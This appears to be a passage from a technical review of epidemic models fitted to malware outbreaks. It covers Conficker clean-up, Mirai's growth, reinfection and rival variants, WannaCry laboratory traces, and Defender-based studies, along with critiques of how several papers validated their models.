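The error from counting addresses varies by country. Machines infected with Torpig used an average of 13 addresses each in Germany, three in the United States and fewer than two in the Netherlands. Germany had less than half as many infected machines as the United States but twice as many addresses, so a ranking by addresses would have wrongly placed Germany above the United States.

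Shorter observation periods reduce the double counting, but they miss machines that are switched off. Böck, Levin and colleagues, in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, correct for address changes instead. If a provider changes a machine's address every d days, the machine uses 1 + T/d addresses on average during T days of observation. With daily changes, that is 29 addresses in four weeks. The method divides the number of addresses at each provider by the expected number per machine, averaged over the provider's typical intervals between changes. In a test on devices whose true number was known, it counted between 89% and 97% of them, even when the simulated observer missed much of their activity.

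For part of Mirai, a botnet of home devices, the method gave an estimate of about 2,980 machines behind 3,387 addresses on an average day. Over 28 days, it gave only about 8,654 machines for 37,389 addresses. The number of machines was higher over the longer period because some were cleaned and others newly infected, but the number of addresses grew far more.

Address changes affect the parameters of an epidemic model as well as its population. When an infected machine gets a new address, the old address stops scanning and the new one starts. A model that treats addresses as hosts, as *Hybrid Epidemics* does, counts this as one recovery and one infection, although the machine was infected throughout. The model therefore overestimates both the recovery rate and the infection rate.

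Even a perfect conversion from addresses to machines would miss infections that nobody observed. On 25 January 2009, a Conficker sinkhole recorded 1.51 million addresses and CAIDA's telescope recorded 1.27 million, but only 580,722 appeared in both. If the two sets had been independent random samples of the same population, the overlap would imply about 3.3 million addresses in total, a third of them in neither set. This estimate is rough because the samples were not fully independent and some of the addresses may have had nothing to do with Conficker. CAIDA also thought that the undetected share could be significant.

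### Six years of clean-up

Machines infected with Conficker contacted a new list of domain names every day for instructions. From early 2009, a group of companies and researchers registered or blocked these names and directed the machines to sinkholes. The attackers lost control of most of the botnet and eventually abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) uses the sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to compare how quickly 62 countries cleaned up their infected machines.

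To limit double counting, the study used the average number of addresses seen per hour. It then divided this average by the country's number of broadband subscribers. The hourly average misses machines that are offline, but a constant undercount does not change the estimated rate of decline. The study excluded India because providers there often put many customers behind one address, and there was no clear way to correct for this.

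Asghari and colleagues tried the SIR model first, and it fitted reasonably well. But the model does not allow for reinfection, which was a serious problem for some companies, and its constant rates were unlikely to hold for six years. For some countries, several combinations of parameters fitted equally well. They point out that this may not matter for predicting an outbreak, but it rules out comparing the parameters of different countries to judge their policies.

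They replaced it with a purely descriptive curve in two parts:

before the peak: L / (1 + e^(−K(t−T)))

after the peak: H e^(−δ(t−t_p))

The first part of the curve is logistic growth towards a ceiling L. The second starts at the peak, at time t_p and height H, and falls by a constant percentage per week. The curve explained at least 95% of the variation over time in every country. Its parameters describe how fast the infection grew and shrank but don't identify the causes, so the researchers looked for explanations in other data.

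In the median country, δ was 0.009 per week, a decline of 37% a year. If there were no new infections, the average infection would last a little over two years at that rate, compared with 156 minutes in the first-day model. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

The height of the peak varied much more between countries than the rate of decline did, ranging from about 0.01% to over 1% of broadband subscribers. Part of the difference came from how many people used Windows XP or Vista, the main vulnerable systems. The rate of unlicensed software use and an index of information technology development together explained 78% of the remaining variation. At the same level of development, countries one standard deviation above the mean in unlicensed software use had peaks 5.5 times as high as countries one standard deviation below it. A causal link is plausible because people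 with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, but other differences between the countries could also explain the result.

Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers notify and support customers with infected machines. Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had no visible effect on the growth, peak or decline of Conficker infections. The test for a difference in the rate of decline gave a p-value of 0.54. Only a handful of countries had such centres, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said that providers had received the Conficker data, but the providers may have ignored a botnet that no longer had a controller. Staff in Germany added that much of the country's response came before its centre opened.

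In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista. Owners of infected machines were apparently less likely than others to replace or upgrade their computers. Two North American internet providers that had notified their customers reported that some repeatedly ignored the warnings and others were reinfected soon after cleaning their machines.

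## Mirai, 2016

Mirai began to spread on 1 August 2016 among home routers, security cameras, video recorders and other simple internet-connected devices. Its operators used them to flood websites and internet companies with traffic, and that autumn they knocked several well-defended targets offline. Researchers later fitted a scanning-worm model, adjusted for password guessing, to the first wave. The same curve could not have fit the following months, when owners restarted devices, rival groups fought over them, and a new exploit reached routers that the original Mirai could not infect.

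### Guessing passwords

At first Mirai spread by guessing passwords rather than by exploiting software flaws. An infected device, or bot, probed random addresses for devices that accepted logins over Telnet, an old protocol for controlling a machine remotely. If one answered, the bot tried up to ten username and password pairs from a built-in list of 62, many of them factory settings. When a pair worked, the bot reported it to the attackers' server, and a separate program, the loader, then logged in and installed the malware. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traces these steps in Mirai's source code, which had appeared on a hacker forum on 30 September 2016.

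Mirai deleted its own file after starting and ran only in memory, so restarting the device removed it. The device was then as vulnerable as before because its password hadn't changed. While running, Mirai shut down the programs that accept remote logins and killed any competing malware it found, which closed the device to other attackers until the next restart.

### Seven months of counts

Mirai was unusually easy to recognise because each of its probes repeated the destination address in a field that normally holds a random number. This would happen by chance about once in 4.3 billion packets. Antonakakis and colleagues searched for this pattern in traffic from July 2016 to February 2017 to a network telescope with 4.7 million addresses. They found 116.2 billion such probes from 55.4 million addresses. Devices change addresses, so the researchers estimated the botnet's size from the number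 of devices scanning at the start of each hour. This count leaves out devices that sent fewer than about five probes a second.

"Understanding the Mirai Botnet" combined network telescope data with more than 1,000 malware samples, logs from the companies under attack, internet-wide scans that helped identify the infected devices, and domain name records that linked groups of control servers.

| Time | Infected devices |
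|---|---|
| First minute | 834 |
| First 10 minutes | 11,000 |
| First 20 hours | 64,500 |
| September 2016 | 200,000–300,000 |
| End of November 2016 | 600,000 (peak) |
| End of February 2017 | about 100,000 |

Antonakakis and colleagues put Mirai's initial doubling time at 75 minutes, about twice the 37 minutes they quote for Code Red. But the 37-minute figure probably comes from the error described in the Slammer section. At the corrected doubling time of 26 minutes, Code Red grew nearly three times as fast as Mirai.

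The 75-minute doubling time does not fit the first ten minutes. At that rate, 834 bots would have infected only about 70 more devices in the next nine minutes, but the count rose by more than 10,000. Some of the rise reflects late detection, since a bot sending six probes a second took about two minutes on average to reach the telescope. The attackers had probably also prepared a list of targets. A single address at a US hosting company had scanned for about two hours that night and stopped 40 minutes before the botnet appeared.

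A doubling time of 75 minutes also doesn't fit the rest of the day, so it can describe only part of the first day's curve. At that rate, growth from 11,000 to 64,500 devices, about two and a half doublings, would have taken a little over three hours, but it took almost twenty.

Antonakakis and colleagues suggest three reasons for the slow start: weak devices on slow connections, the low success rate of password guessing, and a possible bottleneck at the loader. A loader bottleneck seems unlikely if the loader infected some 10,000 devices within minutes, because a logistic outbreak among 110,000 devices with a doubling time of 75 minutes would have required at most about four new infections a second.

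### A fit to the first wave

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *IoT Security*, built the other two reasons into the SI model. Let I be the number of bots, N the number of vulnerable devices, r the number of addresses a bot tries per second, and Ω the number of addresses it chooses from. Then

dI/dt = (r/Ω) (N − I) (1 − βI/N)^α q I

The factor q is the chance that a bot guesses a vulnerable device's password. If the device accepts one of the 62 pairs and the bot makes ten random guesses, q = 1 − (61/62)^10, or 0.15. Most encounters with a vulnerable device therefore fail, but another bot can try later.

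Here β is the ratio of vulnerable devices to all devices with an open Telnet port, whereas in the earlier models it was the infection rate. The term βI/N is therefore the share of open Telnet devices that carry Mirai. The bracket containing it represents congestion, and the exponent α controls how strongly infection slows as the botnet grows. With β = 0.2 and α = 3, the infection rate falls by at most 49%, since 0.8³ is 0.51. In the two-factor model of Code Red, the same exponent reduced the rate by 78% when only 40% of the machines were infectious.

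The justification for β doesn't match the equation. Ling and colleagues include β because bots also send traffic to Telnet devices whose passwords are not on the list. A smaller β means more of these devices for every vulnerable one, and so more wasted traffic, but in the equation it reduces congestion.

In a simulation of Mirai's scanning on a small artificial network with 1,270 vulnerable devices, the worm took an average of 31 seconds to infect 99% of them. The equation gave 34 seconds, so it roughly describes the scanning procedure. Whether it also describes the real outbreak depends on the parameters.

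| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable devices, N | 110,000 | Record of the outbreak being fitted |
| Addresses, Ω | 3,417,112,576 | IPv4 without the ranges that Mirai skips |
| Scan rate, r | 27 per second | Chosen, then compared with measured bandwidth |
| Chance of guessing the password, q | 0.15 | Source code |
| Vulnerable share of open Telnet devices, β | 0.2 | Rounded from a survey figure of 17.6% |
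| Congestion exponent, α | 3 | Adjustable |

While I is small, the congestion factor is close to 1, so β and α don't affect early growth. The growth rate is then

K = rNq/Ω = 27 × 110,000 × 0.15 / 3,417,112,576 = 0.00013 per second

or 0.47 per hour. The doubling time, ln 2/K, is 89 minutes, against a measured 75. Without the factor q it would be 13 minutes, so the allowance for password guessing accounts for most of the difference between Mirai and a worm that infects every vulnerable device it finds.

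An error of less than 20% is good, but the test was not very demanding, because N came from the data under study and r was not measured directly. Ling and colleagues calculate that 27 probes a second use about 2,000 bytes a second and call this reasonable given the telescope data. In those data, most bots scanned at under 250 bytes a second, or at most about six probes a second. At that rate, the predicted doubling time would be more than six hours.

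The higher value is still possible. Antonakakis and colleagues warn that their figure is an underestimate, because bots paused their scanning to guess passwords and carry out attacks. Growth depends on the mean scan rate, which a minority of fast devices could raise far above the typical rate.

Ling and colleagues report that the critical points of their curve match the telescope record well, despite jitter in the data. The timing of those points depends on the initial number of bots, which is missing from their list of parameter values. With the listed values, the curve reaches 64,500 devices after 20 hours if it starts with about two dozen bots, but the telescope detected 834 in the first minute. If the curve started with the 11,000 detected in the first ten minutes, it would reach 64,500 in less than seven hours. The model can therefore match the botnet's size late on the first day only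 if it starts with far fewer bots than the telescope detected in the first minute.

The vulnerable population was also larger than the first plateau. In September, before the source code was released, the botnet already had 200,000 to 300,000 devices, well above the assumed N of 110,000. Ling and colleagues did not try to fit this later growth because, they explain, network administrators were responding to the attacks and new variants had complicated the curve.

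### Reboot and reinfection

A restart returned a device to the susceptible state, as the SIS model assumes. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tested how long a device stayed clean afterward. The researchers infected seven devices in a laboratory, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet. The restart stopped Mirai on all seven, but six caught it again. Their average reinfection times ranged from under two minutes for a router to 47 minutes for a storage unit. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours because it refused all logins for half an hour after each wrong password.

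The six devices were infected after an average of 21 minutes. At that speed, a device that its owner restarted every day would still be infected more than 98% of the time.

These times also provide a rough check on the scan rate. With 200,000 active bots, the values in Ling and colleagues' model predict one successful attack on each vulnerable device every 70 minutes, about three times the laboratory average. At six probes a second, the predicted interval is more than five hours. The higher scan rate fits better, although by then variants with different password lists were attacking the same devices.

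The same researchers got a very different result with customers of a European internet provider. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned infected customers to three groups. The provider cut 40 off from most of the internet and showed them instructions, e-mailed another 40, and told 43 nothing for two weeks. After 14 days, 92% of the first group were clean, compared with 77% of those e-mailed and 74% of those told nothing. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant.

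A customer counted as clean only if no sign of Mirai appeared in the following 21 days either. In an earlier group of 97 customers the provider had cut off, only five were infected again in the five months after this kind of follow-up.

The laboratory results therefore fit the SIS model, while the customers' devices behaved more like recovered hosts in the SIR model. Nobody knows what protected them. Of the 60 customers who remembered reading a notification, 22 had disconnected a device and 22 had changed a password. That may explain the results for the notified groups, but not for the group that received no warning. Çetin and colleagues used the provider's customer records to rule out changes of IP address, but could not completely rule out that other malware, without Mirai's mark, had taken over the devices. About 37% of the infections in the group without notification disappeared within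 an hour, perhaps because some owners had connected the device only briefly.

These clean-up times measure how long a device took to disappear from the data for good, so a modeller also cannot use them as the length of an infection. A device that restarted and caught Mirai again within minutes counted as infected throughout. The median was 66 hours in the group without notification. It was 198 hours in the provider's business network, possibly because companies leave more devices running all the time.

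### Why more compartments do not settle it

An SEIRS model, in which devices go from susceptible to exposed, infected, recovered and then susceptible again, can represent both the laboratory and the field results. For Mirai, an exposed device could be one whose password a bot has reported but which the loader has not yet infected. A recovered device could be one that its owner has disconnected or moved behind a firewall, and it becomes susceptible again if the owner undoes the change.

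Let s, e, i and v be the shares of devices that are susceptible, exposed, infected and protected. With β as the infection rate again, σ as the loader's rate, ρ as the restart rate, γ as the rate of protection and ω as the rate at which protection ends, the equations are

ds/dt = −β s i + ρ i + ω v

de/dt = β s i − σ e

di/dt = σ e − (ρ + γ) i

dv/dt = γ i − ω v

The usual SEIRS model sends every infected host through the recovered state. Here the term ρ i returns restarted devices directly to the susceptible group. The reproduction number R0 is β/(ρ + γ), and if it is above 1, the endemic level is

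i = (1 − 1/R0) / (1 + (ρ + γ)/σ + γ/ω)

Suppose R0 is 10 and the loader works so quickly that the term with σ is negligible. If no owner protects a device, the endemic level is 90% of devices. If owners protect a tenth of the infected devices each day and the protection lasts 30 days on average, γ/ω is 3 and the endemic level is 22.5%. A steady botnet of 250,000 could therefore mean 278,000 vulnerable devices in the first case or 1.1 million in the second.

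These cases cannot be distinguished in the telescope data, because susceptible, exposed and protected devices all send no probes. A model with the wrong rates could therefore still fit the curve of active bots well. Testing the model would require tracking individual devices closely enough to tell a restart from lasting protection, which even the study of the provider's customers could not do.

### Rival botnets

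After the source code became public, anyone could start a version of Mirai. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. The original botnet dominated until early October, but two newer ones overtook it within weeks. The researchers' telescope count combines these botnets because most variants kept the same mark in their probes.

A simple model of competition shows what the total conceals. Suppose variants A and B attack the same devices, and each locks the other out of any device it infects. If s = 1 − i_A − i_B is the share still free, then

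di_A/dt = β_A s i_A − γ_A i_A

di_B/dt = β_B s i_B − γ_B i_B

Variant A stops growing when s falls to 1/R_A, where R_A = β_A/γ_A. If R_B is smaller than R_A, each bot of variant B then causes fewer than one new infection on average, and B dies out. The model therefore predicts that only one variant survives when they all share one pool of devices.

Many Mirai variants coexisted. In early 2018, Griffioen and Doerr studied them with 7,500 honeypots, decoys that imitated vulnerable devices. The honeypots recorded 300 million login attempts over six weeks, and the researchers identified each attacking variant by the commands it sent after logging in (Griffioen, 2022, *Cyber Threat Intelligence*). A weakness in Mirai's random number generator also let them calculate when each infection had begun. They followed 39 variants on about 200,000 devices and found that devices often switched from one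 variant to another, either when they were reinfected after a restart or when a rival variant took them over.

The variants competed for devices on unequal terms. Some specialised in the devices common in particular networks, and their operators changed password lists in response to rivals. A variant with a password that no other variant used had some devices to itself. Griffioen also reports that the malware crashed comparatively quickly on routers, so an infection could end without the owner doing anything.

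Griffioen's *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* concludes that Mirai and its variants would have died out if their operators had not kept infecting devices through separate loader infrastructure. IBM's researchers had found a similar pattern in the companies they monitored, where viruses below the epidemic threshold kept arriving from outside.

If loaders cause a share f of new infections and the botnet's size is steady, each bot causes 1 − f new infections on average. This reproduction number is below 1 for any steady botnet with outside help, even one that could survive alone. Without the loaders, more devices would be uninfected, so each bot would find victims more easily. The botnet would die out only if R0, the reproduction number when all vulnerable devices are uninfected, were also below 1.

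In 2016 Mirai probably exceeded that threshold. With a doubling time of 75 minutes, each bot caused about 0.55 infections an hour, so it had to last only about two hours to replace itself. By 2018 owners had secured some devices and rival malware occupied many others, so the earlier growth rate is weak evidence of whether any one variant could still spread unaided.

### A changing population

The peak of 600,000 infections came from a new exploit. On 26 November 2016, bots began to attack a flaw, unrelated to Telnet passwords, in the remote management system of certain home routers. Several European networks suddenly joined the most infected networks. By 10 December they had dropped back, probably because Deutsche Telekom and other providers had patched their customers' routers. A model with a fixed N cannot produce this second rise. Adding the new routers on 26 November would reproduce it,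 but nobody could have inferred the date or the number of routers from the earlier curve.

The attack disrupted many more routers than it added to the botnet. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, it took more than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline, more than the number of bots worldwide at the peak. A modeller who used the outage to estimate infections would have greatly overestimated them.

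The decline to 100,000 bots was just as uneven. Between 21 September and the end of February, three networks in Colombia, Vietnam and Brazil accounted for 30% of the bots lost. Telefónica Colombia lost 38,589, or 98.5% of its bots. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that some network operators had taken action. An SIR model would represent this as a moderate recovery rate everywhere instead of a very high one in a few networks.

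Some of Mirai's descendants later shared almost no victims. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023), in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, tracked two of them, Hajime and Mozi, for more than eight months. Both still guessed Telnet passwords, but they had only four infection methods in common, out of Hajime's ten and Mozi's 15. Their infected IP addresses overlapped by 0.8%. This only approximates the share of devices in common, because addresses change, but it is low enough that a model of these two botnets would need a separate N for each instead of the competition model's single contested population.

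Mozi also copies itself into a device's startup files, so it returns after a restart, whereas Hajime has to infect the device again. In the SIS model, this persistence lowers the recovery rate γ and so raises R0 = β/γ, even if the malware spreads no faster. Persistent malware takes more work to remove, and Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues note in *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* that generic advice to owners does not account for it.

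An update in late 2023 was meant to dismantle Mozi, and many people considered the botnet dead. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, found it still infecting devices more than two years later. Unlike the Mirai variants of 2018, it had kept spreading with nobody maintaining it. Its ability to survive restarts probably helped, but Mozi also differed from those variants in its exploits, its victims and its peer-to-peer control system, so the comparison does not show how much.

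## WannaCry traces and antivirus records: choosing between models

Several models with different compartments could have produced Mirai's curve of active bots. One way to choose between them is to fit them all to the same data and compare how well they fit. Few researchers have done this, because most work on malware models stops at theory and simulation. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) describes 13 earlier models, some with compartments for quarantined, vaccinated or carrier machines, and reports that none of the 13 papers fitted its model to real malware. Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues selected these papers as background to their own work, so the count is not an estimate for the whole field. Researchers did fit models to most of the worms in the earlier sections. No published study appears to have fitted an epidemic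 model to Shai-Hulud, the worm that spread in September 2025 through packages on npm, a registry of JavaScript code.

### WannaCry in a laboratory

WannaCry, a worm that encrypts files and demands a ransom, affected more than 200,000 Windows computers after it appeared in 2017. The WannaCry traces that Chernikova and colleagues studied come from a closed network of 51 virtual machines, all running a vulnerable version of Windows, with outside traffic blocked. They call these real-world attack traces, though none come from the 2017 outbreak. Each of the 15 runs started from one infected machine, and the worm used one, four or eight scanning threads and paused for half a second to 20 seconds between scans.

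A machine counted as infected once it tried to connect to another machine through the file-sharing service that WannaCry exploits. The logs of each run include 34 to 37 contacted machines, of which only five to ten became infected. The traces therefore show how the worm's code behaves on a small network, but not how it moved between organisations or how quickly owners patched their computers.

Chernikova and colleagues compared the SI, SIS and SIR models, the SEIR model (SIR with a delay before an infected machine becomes infectious) and a model of their own called SIIDR. In SIIDR, an infected machine can go dormant for a while and then start scanning again. With z as the share of dormant machines, φ as the rate at which machines go dormant and ψ as the rate at which they resume, the equations are

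ds/dt = −β s i

di/dt = β s i − γ i − φ i + ψ z

dz/dt = φ i − ψ z

dr/dt = γ i

Dormant machines neither infect others nor recover, so an infected machine still spends an average of 1/γ scanning before it recovers. R0 is therefore β/γ, as in the SIR model, and the outbreak eventually reaches the same share of machines, though dormancy makes it take longer.

The idea of a dormant state came from the traffic logs. If infected machines attacked at a constant average rate, the gaps between attempts would follow an exponential distribution. Chernikova and colleagues used the quartile coefficient of dispersion to measure how much the gaps varied. The coefficient is (Q3 − Q1)/(Q3 + Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the lower and upper quartiles. It is 0.66 for an exponential distribution, but the measured values were about 50% higher, close to the maximum of 1, which suggests bursts of attempts separated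 by long silences.

Infected machines also made their last attempt long before each trace ended, so the researchers included a recovered state. The laboratory had no owners to clean the machines, so "recovered" probably means only that a machine stopped scanning.

### What the Akaike score rewards

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) penalises extra parameters, since they usually improve a fit whether or not they represent anything real:

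AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the model's best parameter values. The model with the lowest score is the best of those compared. Chernikova and colleagues fitted the cumulative number of infected machines by least squares, for which the criterion becomes

AIC = 2k + n ln σ²

where n is the number of data points and σ² is the mean squared error. SIIDR has four parameters and SIR has two, so SIIDR starts 4 points behind.

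| Threads and pause | SIS | SIR | SEIR | SIIDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thread, 0.5 seconds | 143 | 114 | −8 | −126 |
| 1 thread, 20 seconds | 559 | 696 | −63 | 700 |
| 4 threads, 0.5 seconds | 76 | −45 | −143 | −166 |
| 8 threads, 1 second | 91 | 51 | −99 | −116 |
| 8 threads, 5 seconds | 104 | −35 | −87 | −121 |

SIIDR had the lowest score on 14 of the 15 traces. The exception was the trace with one thread and a 20-second pause, where almost nothing happened until the count jumped to seven at the end. SIIDR scored 4 points worse than SIR on that trace, exactly the penalty for two extra parameters that did not improve the fit. The companion paper *Cyber Network Resilience against Self-Propagating Malware Attacks* (2022) reports that the plain SI model did much worse than SIIDR, with a score of 277 on the third trace in the table.

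SIIDR's smallest winning margin was 17 points over SEIR, on the trace with eight threads and a one-second pause. Only seven machines became infected in that trace, far too few to justify the confidence that even this margin implies. By the usual interpretation, a model that scores Δ points worse than another has e^(Δ/2) times less support from the data, so SEIR would have about 5,000 times less support than SIIDR.

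The formula wrongly treats every time step as an independent observation. In a cumulative count, a late infection lowers the curve at every step until it occurs, so the errors at neighbouring steps are nearly the same. If seven infections are recorded over 100 time steps, n is 100, and a 4% reduction in mean squared error is enough to justify two extra parameters. With ten independent observations, it would take a 33% reduction. Recording the same outbreak twice as often would roughly double the margins between models without adding any information.

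AIC also ranks only the models being compared, all of which treated every machine as vulnerable at the start. On that assumption, the SI model cannot explain why the worm stopped after infecting about a fifth of the machines. SIIDR can explain it with an R0 close to 1, and on nine of the 15 traces its best-scoring values of β and γ were equal. But Chernikova and colleagues suggest that some machines may have been immune. If only eight machines had been vulnerable, a worm that infected eight would have infected every machine it could, and even an SI model might have fitted the trace well. It was similarly unclear from the Code Red data whether that worm had run out of victims.

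The estimated rates are even less certain than the choice of model. For the trace with four threads and a one-second pause, the best-scoring values were β = 0.11 and γ = 0.01, which give an R0 of 11. A second method, which estimates a range of plausible values for each parameter, gave averages of 0.17 and 0.11, or an R0 of about 1.5. For the trace with four threads and a half-second pause, it gave a β of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.26. Those figures are close to the mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.29 for a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, so the trace provided almost no information about β. Only five machines became infected in that run, and the companion paper excluded such small outbreaks from its parameter estimates.

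Chernikova and colleagues proved that perfect data on new infections would determine all four rates if the population size were known. In practice, they found that β and γ were correlated for some traces and that several combinations of values could fit equally well. They recommend measuring other states besides the number of infected machines.

The gaps between attempts are better evidence for dormancy than the AIC scores are, because the researchers measured the gaps directly. But the pause between scans was a setting in the experiment, and several threads that scan together and then wait could produce similar gaps without a separate dormant state.

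### Shape and size in antivirus records

*Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations* (Levy, Rubin and Yom-Tov, 2019) compared models on malware that had spread among ordinary users. The researchers used reports from Microsoft's Defender antivirus software between April 2017 and April 2018. The reports included files that Defender had not yet recognised as malware, so the researchers could identify the machines a malicious file had reached before Defender detected it. For each file seen on at least 200 machines, they counted the new machines it appeared on each day.

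They fitted two versions of the SIR model. The peer-to-peer version is the usual one, in which infected machines infect others. In the central-source version, machines catch the malware from a website or server, and the equation for the susceptible share becomes

ds/dt = −β s

The infected share i drops out because a visitor to a malicious website is at the same risk however many other visitors have caught the malware. For each version, Levy and colleagues calculated a set of curves from ten values each of the initial number of infections, R0 and the recovery rate. They then chose the curve that correlated best with the daily counts, allowing shifts of up to 25 days, and classified the file by the version that produced the better curve.

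Their main test used 130 files that antivirus protection had hardly affected, because it came late or not at all. They classified 31 as peer-to-peer and 99 as central-source.

To check the classifications, a security expert examined 30 files and could determine how 18 of them spread. The model correctly identified all six peer-to-peer files but misclassified five of the 12 central-source files. It was right for 13 of the 18, or 72%, while calling every file central-source would have been right for 67%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.48. Two of the five misclassified files also had some ability to spread between machines, and leaving them out raises kappa to 0.64. Every error was a central-source file classified as peer-to-peer, so a substantial part of the 31 files classified as peer-to-peer may have come from a server.

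The average correlation between the best curve and the daily counts was only 0.30, with 0.35 for central-source files and 0.16 for peer-to-peer files. If this is an ordinary correlation coefficient, the curve accounted for about 9% of the day-to-day variation. Part of the mismatch may come from the method, because the paper describes the data as new infections per day but the model curves as the number of machines infected at a given time, and these can have very different shapes.

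Yet the predicted and actual sizes of the outbreaks had a rank correlation of 0.84. The two results are compatible because a model can miss most of the daily ups and downs within an outbreak and still tell large outbreaks from small ones.

How Levy and colleagues predicted the sizes also helps to explain the result. They fitted the curve to a file's first 30 days, scaled it to the number of infections in those days, and added up the whole curve. Suppose three files infect 300, 3,000 and 30,000 machines in the first 30 days and eventually reach 500, 4,000 and 90,000. Doubling the 30-day counts would predict 600, 6,000 and 60,000, giving a rank correlation of 1 without any epidemic model. The correlation would still be 1 if every prediction were ten times too high, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the predictions. To find out how much the model contributed, one would have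 to compare its predictions with a ranking by the 30-day counts alone.

A larger study of Defender records by an overlapping group found that early growth is a poor guide to final size. In *Initial growth rates of malware epidemics fail to predict their reach*, Muchnik, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2021) examined 139,962 malware strains over 21 months and measured how fast each grew in its first 72 hours. For most strains, faster early growth went with a smaller final size, but among the few largest outbreaks it went with a larger one.

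Muchnik and colleagues attribute this to large differences in how easily machines catch malware. The most frequently infected 0.6% of machines accounted for 10% of all infections. A typical strain spreads quickly among such machines at first, then slows down once few of them are left to infect. A homogeneous SIR model fitted to the first few days would apply their high infection rate to every machine and overestimate the outbreak. The strains that became very large had infected more of the machines that rarely caught malware, which the researchers found to be an excellent early sign of a large outbreak.

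This does not contradict the rank correlation of 0.84, because Levy and colleagues used the number of infections in 30 days, not the growth rate over the first three days. In the larger study, the strains infected an average of 915 machines each, for a total of about 128 million infections, nearly 30 million of them in the first 72 hours. If the 130 files in the earlier study spread similarly, their 30-day counts included much of the final total.

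Levy and colleagues also used their size predictions to study the effect of antivirus updates that arrive during an outbreak. Across 188 files, malware took an average of 51 days to die out if it had infected less than 60% of the predicted total when the update came, and 164 days if it had infected more. They interpret this as a threshold beyond which removal becomes much harder. But errors in the predictions could produce a similar pattern. If the model underestimates an outbreak's size, the infected share looks too high, and the outbreak also lasts longer than expected because it still has many machines left to infect.

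### A dataset without an outbreak

In *Internet malware propagation*, Ghosh and Kumar (2026) present an SEIRV (susceptible, exposed, infected, recovered, vaccinated) model of malware on household and other connected devices. They report calibrating it with virus propagation data from the "Windows Malware Dataset with PE API Calls".

That dataset does not appear to contain any such data. Its page, *malware api class*, describes records of malware running in a sandbox, an isolated test computer. *Deep learning based Sequential model for malware analysis* explains how the dataset's creators ran each malware sample separately, logged its requests to Windows, and used the VirusTotal service to classify it. The finished dataset covers 7,107 samples. It can help train software to recognise malware, which is also the subject of the paper that Ghosh and Kumar cite for it, *Data augmentation based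 malware detection using convolutional neural networks* (Catak, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021). The records show what a program does on one test computer, but not how many other computers it infected or when.

Ghosh and Kumar do not explain how they obtained infection counts from these records. The counts may come from a 2024 paper on forecasting cyber epidemics by Kovtun and colleagues, which Ghosh and Kumar cite. The fit cannot show that the model describes a real outbreak until someone traces the counts to one.

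The fit would be weak evidence for the model even with good data. Ghosh and Kumar fitted the model to the cumulative number of infections and let the infection rate β change from week to week. In a simple epidemic model, new infections per unit time equal β s i. Dividing the recorded number of new infections by s i therefore gives a β that reproduces that number exactly, whatever caused the infections. Weekly values allow less freedom than daily ones, but they still let the curve follow changes in the data. Forecasting with such a model would require knowing β for the weeks ahead.

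Cumulative counts make a poor fit look better because they can never fall. Almost any model of an outbreak will also produce a rising total, so the two curves agree on the general trend from the start. Errors in opposite directions cancel out as well. Take a hypothetical outbreak that alternates between 20 and 60 new infections a day, and a model that predicts 40 every day:

| Day | New infections | Predicted | Cumulative infections | Predicted |
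|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 120 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 9 | 20 | 40 | 340 | 360 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 400 | 400 |

The model's R², the share of variation it explains, is 0 for the daily counts and 0.985 for the cumulative counts over the same ten days.

Ghosh and Kumar's model reproduced the cumulative curve reasonably well but departed from the daily counts towards the end. They used the model to estimate how many infections an intervention would prevent, and found that the number falls exponentially the later the intervention starts. This result follows from the model's equations and the fitted β, and they had no data on real interventions to check it against.

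### When the data are part of the model

In November 2026 the same two researchers and a colleague compared four models on CAIDA's Code Red records (Kumar, Ghosh and Kumar 2026, *E-UDE*). They trained each model on the first quarter of the record and tested it on the rest. The simplest model was a single equation for the intensity of the worm's scanning. Their new model, E-UDE, has compartments for susceptible machines, infected machines, defensive response and network congestion, plus a small neural network that corrects the infection rate.

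The models' ranking depended on the measure. The simple equation had a higher correlation with the test data than E-UDE (0.983 against 0.964), but its typical error was almost four times as large (2,464 against 635). Its predictions rose and fell at the right times but were at the wrong level.

Neither measure shows that the models can forecast an outbreak, because both models receive a version of the data they are tested on. The researchers smoothed the recorded scan counts and added them to both equations as an "external forcing" term, which is meant to represent attacks from outside and continues through the test period.

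The fitted parameters of E-UDE suggest that its curve follows the outbreak mainly because this input, the record of the outbreak, drives it. In the fitted model, the worm hardly spreads from machine to machine. The infection rate starts at 0.0026 per hour and machines return to the susceptible state at 1.36 per hour, so an infected machine causes about 0.002 infections before someone cleans it. The formula that the researchers extracted from the neural network lowers the infection rate further. By comparison, Staniford's group estimated growth rates of 1.8 and 0.7 per hour for Code Red's two outbreaks.

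## AgentWorm: projecting agent infection with an SIS model

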